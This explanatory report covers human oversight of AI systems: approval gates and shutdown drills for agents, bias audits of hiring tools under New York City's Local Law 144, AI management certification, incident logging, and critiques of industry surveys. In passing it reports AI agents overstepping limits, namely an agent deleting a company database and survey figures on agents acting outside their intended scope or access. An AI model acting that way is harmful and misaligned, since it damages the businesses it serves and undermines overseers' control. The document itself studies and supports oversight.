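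The chain would do better to require approval only for the ten actions a day that it cannot undo. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes half an hour, about as long as clicking through all 200. The other 190 would run without approval, so the chain would depend on its refund limits and on being able to reverse the agent's changes. It can also group related changes and show the approver what will be different afterward. Railway's dashboard does this with "staged changes", which take effect only after the user has reviewed them together.

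BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags*, which summarizes a 2026 poll, estimates that only 36% of organizations require human approval for most AI-generated actions. A low figure is not necessarily bad, since an organization that requires approval only for its riskiest actions would not count toward the 36%. A more useful figure would be the share of organizations that require approval for actions they cannot reverse.

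### Stopping an agent

That poll came from ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and related fields. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 56% of respondents did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system because of a security incident, while 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes. The survey also found that 39% did not know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. According to a separate ISACA article on the poll, only 12% had a documented process that their organization tested regularly.

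The respondents included auditors and privacy specialists, some of whom would not normally know how to halt a system, so their organizations may be better prepared than one would infer from the 56% figure. But an estimate of 60 minutes may be too optimistic if the respondent has never tried to halt the system. ISACA also sells training and credentials in AI risk, so it benefits from publicizing gaps.

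PocketOS's database was deleted in seconds, so even a fast shutdown would not have saved it. Stopping an agent helps mainly when the damage builds up over many actions. If a faulty agent sends 20 wrong refunds a minute at $40 each, stopping it after five minutes instead of an hour cuts the loss from $48,000 to $4,000. The hotel chain's daily limit of $2,000 would stop the refunds after two and a half minutes, even if nobody noticed the fault.

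Closing the chat window may not stop an agent, because it may have scheduled tasks or started other programs. The hotel chain would need to revoke the agent's access tokens, stop its waiting tasks and identify unfinished jobs, such as a booking it had canceled but not refunded. Staff also need a way to handle bookings while the agent is off, or managers will hesitate to stop it. ISACA recommends deciding in advance who has the authority to halt a system, under what conditions and how quickly.

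The chain can practice shutdowns on its test system by having a night-shift employee order a stop without warning, then measuring how long the agent keeps acting after the order. The drill also shows whether anyone who can cancel the agent's token is awake at that hour. The chain should repeat it whenever the agent gets a new tool, because canceling the old token may not cut off access to that tool.

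## Bias audits in hiring and certification of AI management

The employees who run a company's guardrails, approvals and shutdown drills may be slow to admit that these controls don't work. In an audit, someone who does not run the system examines it against a stated standard and reports the result. Even a thorough audit of a hiring tool may change nothing if only the manager who bought the tool reads it. The table compares four kinds of audit.

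| Kind of audit | Who orders it | What the auditor examines | Standard | Who sees the result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company's board or chief auditor | For example, whether recruiters follow the AI policy | Company policy, the law or a framework such as COSO's | Managers and the board | Managers fix weaknesses or accept the risk |
| Independent bias audit in New York City | The employer, because a law requires it | How often a hiring tool selects people of each sex and race | A formula with no passing score | Anyone who finds the summary on the employer's website | Nothing automatic |
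| Certification | The company, often to satisfy customers | How the company manages AI | The requirements of a published standard | Customers see the certificate, and the company sees the findings | The company corrects failures to get or keep the certificate |
| Audit by outside researchers | The researchers | Whatever they can test from outside | One the researchers choose | The public | Publicity, and perhaps a better product |

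Internal auditors can see confidential records, but they work for the company. Independent auditors are outsiders, but the company usually chooses and pays them, so those who want to be rehired have a reason to be lenient.

### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses a covered tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

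The auditor mainly calculates the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool advances 500 men and 380 women. The selection rates are 50% and 38%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.38/0.50, or 0.76. The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial or ethnic group and for combinations of race and sex.

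US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a selection method may discriminate. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing the figure. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law imposes no duties when an audit finds a disparity, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law relies on applicants to avoid unfair employers, and on publicity and the risk of discrimination claims to push employers toward fairer tools.

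The ratio can mislead when there are few applicants. If only 100 men and 100 women had applied and the tool had advanced 50 and 38, the ratio would again be 0.76. But a gap that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time even if the tool treated both sexes alike.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the highest scorers. If 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, the women's rate is 0.92 times the men's, which is close to parity. If the employer then interviews the 100 highest scorers and 70 of them are men, the women's interview rate is only 0.43 times the men's.

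### Why missing audits are hard to interpret

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers searched for bias audits at 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, so these figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers use the same software in different ways, the law may require only one of them to get an audit.

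An employer with no visible audit might not use such a tool. It might also be unaware of the law, believe that the law doesn't cover it, or still be looking for an auditor. Or it might have an audit but prefer not to publish it, or have put the report where applicants can't find it. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

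Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had complied by not using its tools for New York City jobs, which is an effect of the law but does not make the tools fairer. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

According to Fisher Phillips, a US employment law firm, the law does not cover employers whose managers play the predominant role in decisions. But in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who made the final choice for high-status jobs removed only about a fifth of a severely biased tool's bias. An employer could therefore avoid the audit by adding human review that leaves most of the bias in place.

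Employers with bad results also have a reason to hide them. The penalty for one continuing violation could reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case that uses a published ratio as evidence could cost much more. In the reports that the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The auditors gave impressions rather than counts, but their accounts are consistent with the suspiciously good published results.

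That federal pressure may be weakening. A 2025 executive order put liability for unequal outcomes under scrutiny. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* reports that the Justice Department accused the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, of issuing guidelines that effectively pressured employers to consider race in hiring and promotion. If employers fear federal claims less, they may be more willing to publish a low ratio but less eager to improve it.

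### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 for the period July 2023 to June 2025 and found it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

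The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the publication of results. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of them.

All 32 companies the department reviewed had already published audits, so it could not have found an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing. Publishing nothing is probably a more serious breach than a badly prepared report.

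The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators without them. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because applicants who receive no notice may never learn that software rejected them.

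The department now has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. If the department inspected a random sample of large employers, it could estimate how many of the missing audits are violations. The students could not do this from public websites.

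### What published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the students' finding of nine low ratios out of 386, because one audit can contain many ratios and the later collection was larger.

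Missing information makes even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have. If the tool selected *s* of the group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants did not give the information, the group's true selection rate lies between

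*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 180 of 400 women (45%), which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 36% and the ratio 0.72. If all 100 were women whom it selected, the rate would be 56%, higher than the men's.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Assuming instead that they had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants lowers the figure to 28%, which is still enough to make a narrow pass unconvincing.

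The law allows audits to use test data instead of real applicants' data when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number program, so applicants could not learn from these audits how the real tool behaves. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor reported a failure.

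Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Reports from JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies probably repeated results from the same analyses, so an applicant to one of them could not tell how the tool worked there. Pooling can also hide disparities between jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

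Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for finance jobs. The tool recommends 500 white applicants for each kind of job, but 600 Black applicants for the warehouse and 350 for finance. The ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the white rate is 0.70 in finance, but 0.95 (950/1,000) when the jobs are pooled.

The same thing happened in real hiring data. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics had screened all of these applications between 2018 and 2022 by scoring how applicants played online games. Overall, it recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

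When the researchers examined positions separately, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants that was unlikely to be due to chance. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

The data predate enforcement of the law, the tool was not generative AI, and about 60% of applicants did not report their race. A low ratio does not prove illegal discrimination, and the researchers could not measure how well applicants would have done the job. But the same decisions passed one calculation and failed the other, which is a strong reason to audit each position separately, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend. Separate audits would tell small employers little from a single year's hiring, because the ratio for a position with 40 applicants is very uncertain.

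Group ratios also can't show that a tool rejects the same person everywhere, and an auditor working for one employer would not see the repeated rejections. Of the people who applied to ten positions screened by pymetrics, 4% were not recommended for any of them, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent.

The city's rules also do not specify whether the auditor should examine only the tool or the whole hiring process, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, shows how much this choice can matter. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired. If the rest were men, the impact ratio for women was about 0.93. The study found five disparities at separate stages and in different kinds of work, including ratios of 0.79 for shortlisting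 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs. An audit of the overall figures would not reveal these gaps, though differences in experience or preferred hours could explain part of them.

### Generative AI that ranks or summarizes applicants

Local Law 144 is much easier to apply to a language model that scores applicants from 1 to 10 or ranks them than to one that summarizes résumés, because an auditor can count who scores or ranks well. The city's rules refer to simplified outputs such as scores, tags and rankings, so an employer could argue that they don't cover a three-sentence summary. Summaries could still affect who gets an interview, for example if the model mentions career breaks more often for women than for men, but an auditor can't calculate a selection rate until a recruiter acts on them.

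A more suitable test changes only the name on a résumé. Brookings describes a study that gave language models the same résumés under names that suggested different genders or races. An employer could have its model summarize 500 résumés under two names each, show each recruiter only one of the two summaries for each résumé, and compare the interview decisions. Since the qualifications are identical, a consistent gap would suggest that the name caused it. The test would miss bias triggered by other details, such as attendance at a women's college.

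A yearly audit is also too infrequent for a tool whose model may change several times a year. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias in résumé screening reversed direction between generations of language models and also depended on the prompt. If an auditor reports a ratio of 0.95 in January and the vendor replaces the model in March, the employer will spend most of the year publishing a figure for a model it no longer uses. Data pooled across employers are even less informative, because each employer may write its own prompt. An employer could rerun the name test whenever the model or prompt changes, because the test needs no new applicants.

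### Whether audits make tools fairer

New York's published audits cannot show whether hiring tools have improved. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. It was often unclear whether the vendor had changed the tool between audits, so a better ratio could reflect a fairer tool, different applicants or a different choice of data. The comparison also excludes employers that published nothing.

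An older case offers better evidence that an audit can lead to improvement. In 2018, researchers published a test of commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, and they named IBM, Microsoft and Face++ as the makers. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM, from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft and from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++.

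Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4%, and Kairos's was 22.5%. This suggests that being named publicly made a difference, but the researchers had no earlier results for Amazon or Kairos, so they could not compare how much the named and unnamed companies had improved. The named companies also knew what kind of test to prepare for. A lower error rate on a set of photographs does not establish that fewer people were harmed.

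The face-analysis audit had three advantages over New York's. The researchers did not need a company's permission to publish, gave every product the same photographs, and repeated the test on the new versions. The city could copy part of this by requiring vendors to run a fixed set of résumés through each new version of a tool and publish the results.

### Certification of AI management

An outside body certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, by reading the company's policies and records, then interviewing staff and checking samples of their work. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. It may cover only one product or department, so a customer needs to read its scope.

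The certificate is evidence that controls exist and that staff followed them in the cases the auditor checked. It does not cover the results of any one tool, so a certified employer could still use a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.7.

Newer schemes for AI agents put more weight on testing the product. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced in 2025, combines a review of a company's controls with repeated technical tests of its agent. Repeated tests suit software that changes often. The firm also links certification to insurance. An insurer that pays for an agent's failures has a reason to want tests that predict them, and its claims records could eventually show whether they do. But a firm that earns money from certification has a reason to make the certificate attainable, and for several years serious claims may be too rare to show whether the tests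 predict failures.

The closest figures on whether certification reduces incidents come from cybersecurity. Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed scheme that certifies five basic controls, including firewalls, access control and prompt software updates. The government says that organizations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Ordinary differences in caution probably can't explain a gap that large, because if the controls had no effect, the organizations that adopted them would already have been 12.5 times less likely to claim.

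Differences in company size might explain much more of the gap in claims. Small UK organizations can receive cyber insurance as part of their certification, so the insured group may include many firms with few computers and little worth stealing. Larger companies that buy insurance separately have more to lose and more reason to claim. A fair comparison would match companies by size, industry and type of policy. Even then, the result would apply better to fixed protections, such as blocking an AI agent's access to payroll, than to judgments about whether a model's answers are fair.

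ISO 27001, the information security standard, resembles ISO/IEC 42001 more closely because both are used to certify management systems. Much of the research on it is about why companies seek certification and how they perform financially afterward. Neither is a measure of security breaches, and a company may earn more after certification simply because large customers require their suppliers to be certified.

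Counts of reported breaches could mislead too, because the standard expects certified companies to record breaches, so they may report more of them. Insurance claims would avoid some of this problem. An insurer could compare claims from newly certified companies with claims from similar companies still waiting for their audit, since both groups chose to apply.

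## Company-wide oversight and comparisons between firms

Someone has to decide which AI tools need an audit, a guardrail or a spending cap, and notice when one of these controls stops working. In a large company, this usually requires a named owner for each AI system, a cross-department committee, reports to the board, a log of incidents, rules for escalating serious ones, and a review afterward. Consulting firms and software vendors publish surveys in which companies with more of this oversight do better with AI, but whether those companies also have fewer incidents is much harder to establish.

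### How oversight works

Suppose an energy supplier uses 60 AI tools, one of which drafts replies to customers' billing questions. The head of customer service owns this tool. She decides who may use it, keeps its inventory entry up to date and answers for its mistakes. She also needs the authority to switch it off, which owners often lack. Two-thirds of chief information and technology officers in a June study by IBM (2026) said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control.

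The committee includes people from the legal, security and technology departments as well as the departments that use AI. It approves new uses and can spot problems that a single owner would miss, such as three departments having trouble with the same vendor. It can also become a bottleneck. If departments propose 25 new uses a month and the committee can assess ten, 90 proposals will be waiting after six months, and the next will wait nine months. Many departments would start without approval. If 18 of the 25 are low-risk and their owners can approve them using a checklist, the committee has to assess seven a month.

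The table shows what the supplier could record in its incident log if the vendor updated the model and the billing tool started quoting an expired price.

| Field | Example entry | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Began March 3, found March 12 | Measures how long faults last before anyone notices |
| How the company found out | A customer complained | Helps in judging the company's own checks |
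| System | Billing assistant, with the model version | Connects the incident to the vendor's update |
| Scale | One fault, 140 wrong replies, 31 customers overcharged | Allows a count of faults, replies or customers |
| Loss | $2,300 in refunds | Separates serious incidents from trivial ones |
| Control that failed | Reviewers checked replies against an old price list | Identifies what to fix |
| Amount of use | 9,000 replies in March | Turns the count into a rate, here 1.6% of replies |
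| Follow-up | The pricing manager replaces the list by April 1 | Gives one person a deadline |

Companies could easily forget to record how much their staff use an AI tool. Without that record, a manager who sees incidents double can't tell whether the tool got worse or staff used it twice as much.

Staff at some companies have already built internal databases of failures and incidents reported by users, according to several recent studies cited in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes unclear ownership of AI documentation and a worry among staff that the documentation could become a compliance exercise.

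Escalation rules determine who hears about an incident and how soon. At the energy supplier, the owner might handle losses below $10,000 herself, but have to tell the committee within a day about any fault that affects more than 100 customers. The committee would therefore hear about the 140 wrong replies, even though they cost little. The chief executive and the board would hear about an exposure of customer data the same day. Someone outside the owner's department should decide how serious an incident is, because the owner has a reason to play down her own tool's mistakes.

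A few weeks later, people who do not run the tool review the incident. They ask why the fault arose, why the reviewers missed it and whether other tools have the same weakness. They might find that two more departments use the old price list. The review should end with specific changes, and someone should check a few months later that those changes work.

The board needs much less detail. Apart from any legal duty to oversee such risks, directors need to know how many serious incidents occurred, how long they lasted, how many the company itself detected, and which fixes are overdue. A report that lists only policies and completed training courses would give them almost no idea whether the controls work.

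### What large companies report

In a survey IBM (2026) published in October, 98% of executives said their organization had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% said it had a board committee dedicated to AI. The survey covered 3,221 executives at organizations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Nordqvist, 2026).

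Responsibility was less clear below the board. When IBM asked executives who answers for harm caused by an AI agent, only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. More than half (54%) acknowledged gaps in their oversight of AI from vendors and partners. Only 21% continuously monitored the risks of outside suppliers' AI, so many companies could miss a change like the one that affected the billing tool.

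Four in five executives said an AI incident had reached their board or top management in the past year, and 40% of those organizations changed an AI policy or framework in response. IBM presents the 40% figure as a sign that oversight is lagging. But Nordqvist points out that a company that left its policy alone may still have retrained staff or changed its software. Rewriting the AI policy would not help the energy supplier, for example, because it needs a new price list.

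In September, EY (2026) published a survey of 202 senior AI decision-makers at large public companies in the United States. Of the respondents, 98% had a formal AI policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorized AI agents in their own systems (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). Forty-seven percent knew that their organization had bypassed its own governance process to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*), and 36% had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects.

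Only about four of the 202 companies in EY's figures lacked a policy, which is too few to tell whether having one reduces incidents. Even if all four had an incident, roughly a third of the companies with a policy did too, so a policy is far from sufficient to prevent incidents. Comparing companies that bypassed their process with those that did not would be more informative, but the published summaries don't give incident rates for the two groups.

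The most encouraging finding is about assurance reviews, in which a company formally examines an AI system and its controls. Neely reports that 92% of organizations that used them found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. Finding a fault before launch could plausibly prevent an incident. But the figure does not distinguish a company that found one minor fault in 50 reviews from one that found a serious fault in every review. EY also sells assurance services, so it benefits from the finding.

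Oversight can reduce errors only in the projects it covers. In EY's March survey of technology companies (2026), 52% of departments' AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight. If controls cover only the other 48% and prevent 80% of the errors there, they prevent about 38% of all errors, or less if the unapproved projects are more error-prone.

The surveys report very different incident rates, partly because they count different things. Two of the surveys in the table are about AI agents. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted one for a security vendor, as TechInformed reports. It had 202 respondents, the same number as EY's September survey, but they were different people. The other is a December survey by EY and the research firm Oxford Economics, described in EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

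| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, September | 202 AI decision-makers at large US companies | An AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |
| EMA, in TechInformed | 202 technology and security decision-makers | An agent acting outside its intended scope or access | 65%, including 29% with a measurable impact |
| IBM, October | 3,221 executives in Europe and the Middle East | An AI incident that reached the board or top management in the past year | 80% |
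| EY and Oxford Economics, in EconoTimes | 1,754 business and government leaders | An agent problem or near miss that required action in the past year | 99% |

IBM's 80% also depends on how readily staff report problems to managers. A company whose staff report every minor fault would be in the 80%, while one whose staff hide serious faults might not be.

### Why IBM's 92% needs a comparison group

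IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) states that among organizations that had a breach involving their AI models or applications, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. Such controls limit who can use a model, for example by giving each role its own permissions and requiring a second proof of identity at login. The figure, which comes from IBM's annual report on data breaches, seems to show that controls prevent incidents.

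The report covered 602 organizations, all of which had suffered a data breach. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), 21% of them, or about 126, had an AI-related security incident. Of these, about 116 lacked proper AI access controls and ten had them. To learn whether the controls made a difference, one also needs to know how many of the other 476 organizations lacked them. The table shows how much the answer depends on that number.

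| Share of the other 476 without proper controls | AI incident rate without controls | AI incident rate with controls | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 116 of 578 (20%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | Controls go with more incidents |
| 92% | 116 of 554 (21%) | 10 of 48 (21%) | No difference |
| 85% | 116 of 521 (22%) | 10 of 81 (12%) | Controls go with about half the rate |
| 51% | 116 of 361 (32%) | 10 of 241 (4%) | Controls go with about an eighth of the rate |

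The 92% is the same in every row. It would be alarming if most other organizations had the controls, but not if hardly any did.

As a partial comparison, IBM reports that 40% of all 602 organizations said they used access controls on AI models and data. If that question meant the same thing as the one that produced the 92% figure, the last row of the table would be correct, and the controls would look very effective.

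But the questions may not mean the same thing, because an organization could have some access controls without having "proper" ones. If only 13% of all 602 had proper controls, for example, the numbers would be close to those in the third row. People who have just dealt with an AI breach are also more likely to judge their controls inadequate, while those who have not had one may never have tested theirs.

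A second problem is that IBM studied only organizations that had been breached. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 companies, half have AI access controls, but the controls do nothing, so 100 companies in each half have an AI breach. The companies with controls are larger and attract more ordinary attacks, so 900 of them have only some other kind of breach, compared with 300 of the companies without controls. A researcher who studied only breached companies would find AI breaches in 100 of 1,000 companies with controls (10%) and 100 of 400 without (25%), so the controls would seem to cut the rate by more than half.

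This kind of selection probably could not produce the whole difference in the last row of the earlier table. If the controls had no effect, companies with them would need to suffer other breaches about 11 times as often as companies without them to produce that difference. The uncertain definition of "proper" is the bigger problem. IBM could largely resolve it by publishing, using the same definition, the share of the other 476 organizations that lacked proper controls.

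There are also good reasons to expect access controls to work, as the PocketOS deletion illustrates. But they address security breaches, so they would not have stopped the billing tool from quoting an old price to the right customer.

Comparing IBM's reports from different years also gives little evidence about whether oversight reduces incidents. IBM (2025) found that 13% of organizations had breaches of AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. By 2026, the share of organizations with such breaches had risen to 21%. In the same period, according to ComplexDiscovery, five of the six oversight measures in both reports became less common. For example, strict approval of AI deployments fell from 45% to 38% of organizations, and training on AI risks fell from 36% to 30%. These changes do not establish that weaker oversight caused more breaches, because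 IBM studied different organizations each year and companies were using much more AI by 2026.

The report's methods also limit what it can show about companies in general. The researchers chose organizations by judgment instead of at random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the figures. They did not test whether organizations that declined to take part differed from those that did, and they relied on people's descriptions of their own organizations. IBM sells security products of the kind the report favors, though neither this nor the methods make the figures false.

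### Companies with and without agent controls

EY has twice compared companies according to their oversight. EY (2025) reported that companies with more advanced measures for responsible AI were gaining an advantage over others. According to Insurance Journal, the survey covered 975 top executives in 21 countries. About half of respondents reported improved revenue growth (54%) and cost savings (48%). These are business results, and a company could achieve both while having more incidents. A profitable company can also afford more oversight, so profits may have led to the oversight rather than resulted from it.

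The survey EY (2026) released on December 3 comes closer to comparing incidents. EY says an organization has an "agentic chain of control" if it can monitor most or all of its AI agents, detect their problems and recover from them. Of the 1,754 respondents, 6%, or about 105, said their organization had this. EconoTimes reports that among organizations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with a chain of control said they had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others.

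The gap is probably not due to chance. If the sample were random and all 105 organizations had seen an incorrect action, the true difference would be between about 7 and 23 percentage points. The range would be wider if fewer had seen one.

It is less clear that the controls caused the gap. Stopping every error is easier for a company whose agents make fewer of them. If every company had a 95% chance of stopping each error, a company with five errors would have a 77% chance of stopping them all (0.95⁵), and a company with nine would have a 63% chance. These figures almost match EY's, even though the companies' controls in this example are equally good.

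The comparison could also understate the benefit. Companies that monitor their agents closely notice more errors, so they are more likely to find at least one they failed to stop. A company that monitors poorly may believe it stopped every error because it never saw the ones that got through.

Better controls may also encourage companies to take more risk. Of the respondents with the full set of controls, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. If a company halves the share of agent actions that cause harm but lets its agents take three times as many actions, harmful actions rise by half. The extra work may be valuable enough to justify that increase.

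EY did not ask how severe the problems were, so its comparison would count a company that missed one misspelled name as a failure, the same as a company that stopped 99 small errors but missed one ruinous payment.

### A study of 480 public incidents

Incident records avoid some of the problems of asking executives about their own companies. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz examined cases from the AI Incident Database in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026). They started with 1,365 records and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that involved the oversight of AI systems in use. After they removed scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and similar cases, 480 remained.

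The researchers then used software to search the reports on each incident for evidence that the organization had met requirements from the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and the EU's data protection law. For example, they took words such as "recall" or "shutdown" as a sign that the organization had withdrawn a faulty system.

Of the 24 incidents that organizations had detected through their own monitoring, 21 (87.5%) showed full or partial compliance with the AI Act's requirement to monitor systems after launch, compared with 24 (5.3%) of the 456 that journalists, users, regulators or other outsiders had detected. The gap was smaller for NIST's framework, where 95.8% of internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment, compared with 58.1% of the others.

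The first gap results partly from how the study measured compliance. To decide whether an organization had complied with the AI Act's monitoring requirement, the researchers considered how the incident was detected and any wording about monitoring in the reports. If an organization found its own incident, that counted as evidence of compliance. Monitoring was also one of the five NIST requirements in the study, so the second gap may partly have the same problem.

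A fairer test would leave monitoring out of the score and compare, for example, how often organizations in the two groups compensated victims or withdrew the faulty system. These actions do not follow automatically from how an incident was discovered.

The study's low compliance rates may understate actual compliance. It found no evidence of the AI Act's required monitoring in 77.1% of incidents, but reporters covering a chatbot's bad advice have little reason to describe the company's monitoring program. The figure also doesn't show that 77.1% of organizations broke the law, since the EU has postponed many of the Act's obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery.

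Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that 24 cases is a small sample, that organizations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses incidents that companies find and fix quietly. They still treat the 24 cases as an indication of what better oversight could achieve, and suggest that compliance with the AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85%. That projection is circular in the same way as the coding it is based on.

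The 95% share of incidents found by outsiders is a poor guide to what happens inside companies, because a fault that a company catches before customers notice is unlikely to become public. In the EMA survey, only seven organizations (3.5%) said they most often first learned of an agent's out-of-scope behavior from a customer or partner, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. However, respondents could not report faults that nobody in their company knew about.

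The study could not have shown that monitoring prevents incidents, even with perfect coding, because it included only incidents and so left out any company that had avoided them through monitoring. It is better evidence of how organizations respond after something goes wrong. In 57.5% of cases, they recalled, suspended or removed the system, though mostly in reaction to harm that had already occurred.

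### Why better monitoring can raise the count

A company that improves its oversight may record more incidents even though fewer occur. For example, a company that has 100 incidents a year and detects 20% of them will log 20. If it then appoints owners, improves its monitoring and encourages staff to report mistakes, true incidents might fall to 50 while the share it detects rises to 80%, so it would log 40.

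Reported incidents equal true incidents multiplied by the detection rate. In this example the detection rate quadrupled, so reported incidents would fall only if true incidents fell by more than 75%. A board that judged managers by the number of reported incidents would punish them for detecting more, and they would soon look less hard for incidents.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. If one company reports 40 incidents and another reports 20, the first may simply have better monitoring. A researcher who correlated oversight with reported incidents could wrongly conclude that oversight causes incidents. Adjusting for size and industry would not fix this, because the difference is in what share of its incidents each company detects.

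One solution is to count only incidents that are hard to miss, such as a payment to the wrong supplier that the company had to recover, or a day when customers could not log in. These counts are smaller and take longer to become informative, but they depend less on monitoring. Another solution is to have independent checkers examine a random sample of AI outputs in the same way before and after the change, or at both companies.

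A company can also estimate how many incidents it misses by comparing two ways of finding them, a method biologists use to count animals. If monitoring finds *a* incidents, customer complaints reveal *b*, and *m* appear in both lists, then the estimated total is

*a·b* / *m*.

The share of complaint cases that monitoring also found, *m*/*b*, gives an estimate of the share of all incidents that monitoring finds. The table applies this estimate to the example, assuming that complaints reveal half of all incidents in both years.

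| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents, which the company does not know | 100 | 50 |
| Found by monitoring (*a*) | 20 | 40 |
| Found through complaints (*b*) | 50 | 25 |
| Found both ways (*m*) | 10 | 20 |
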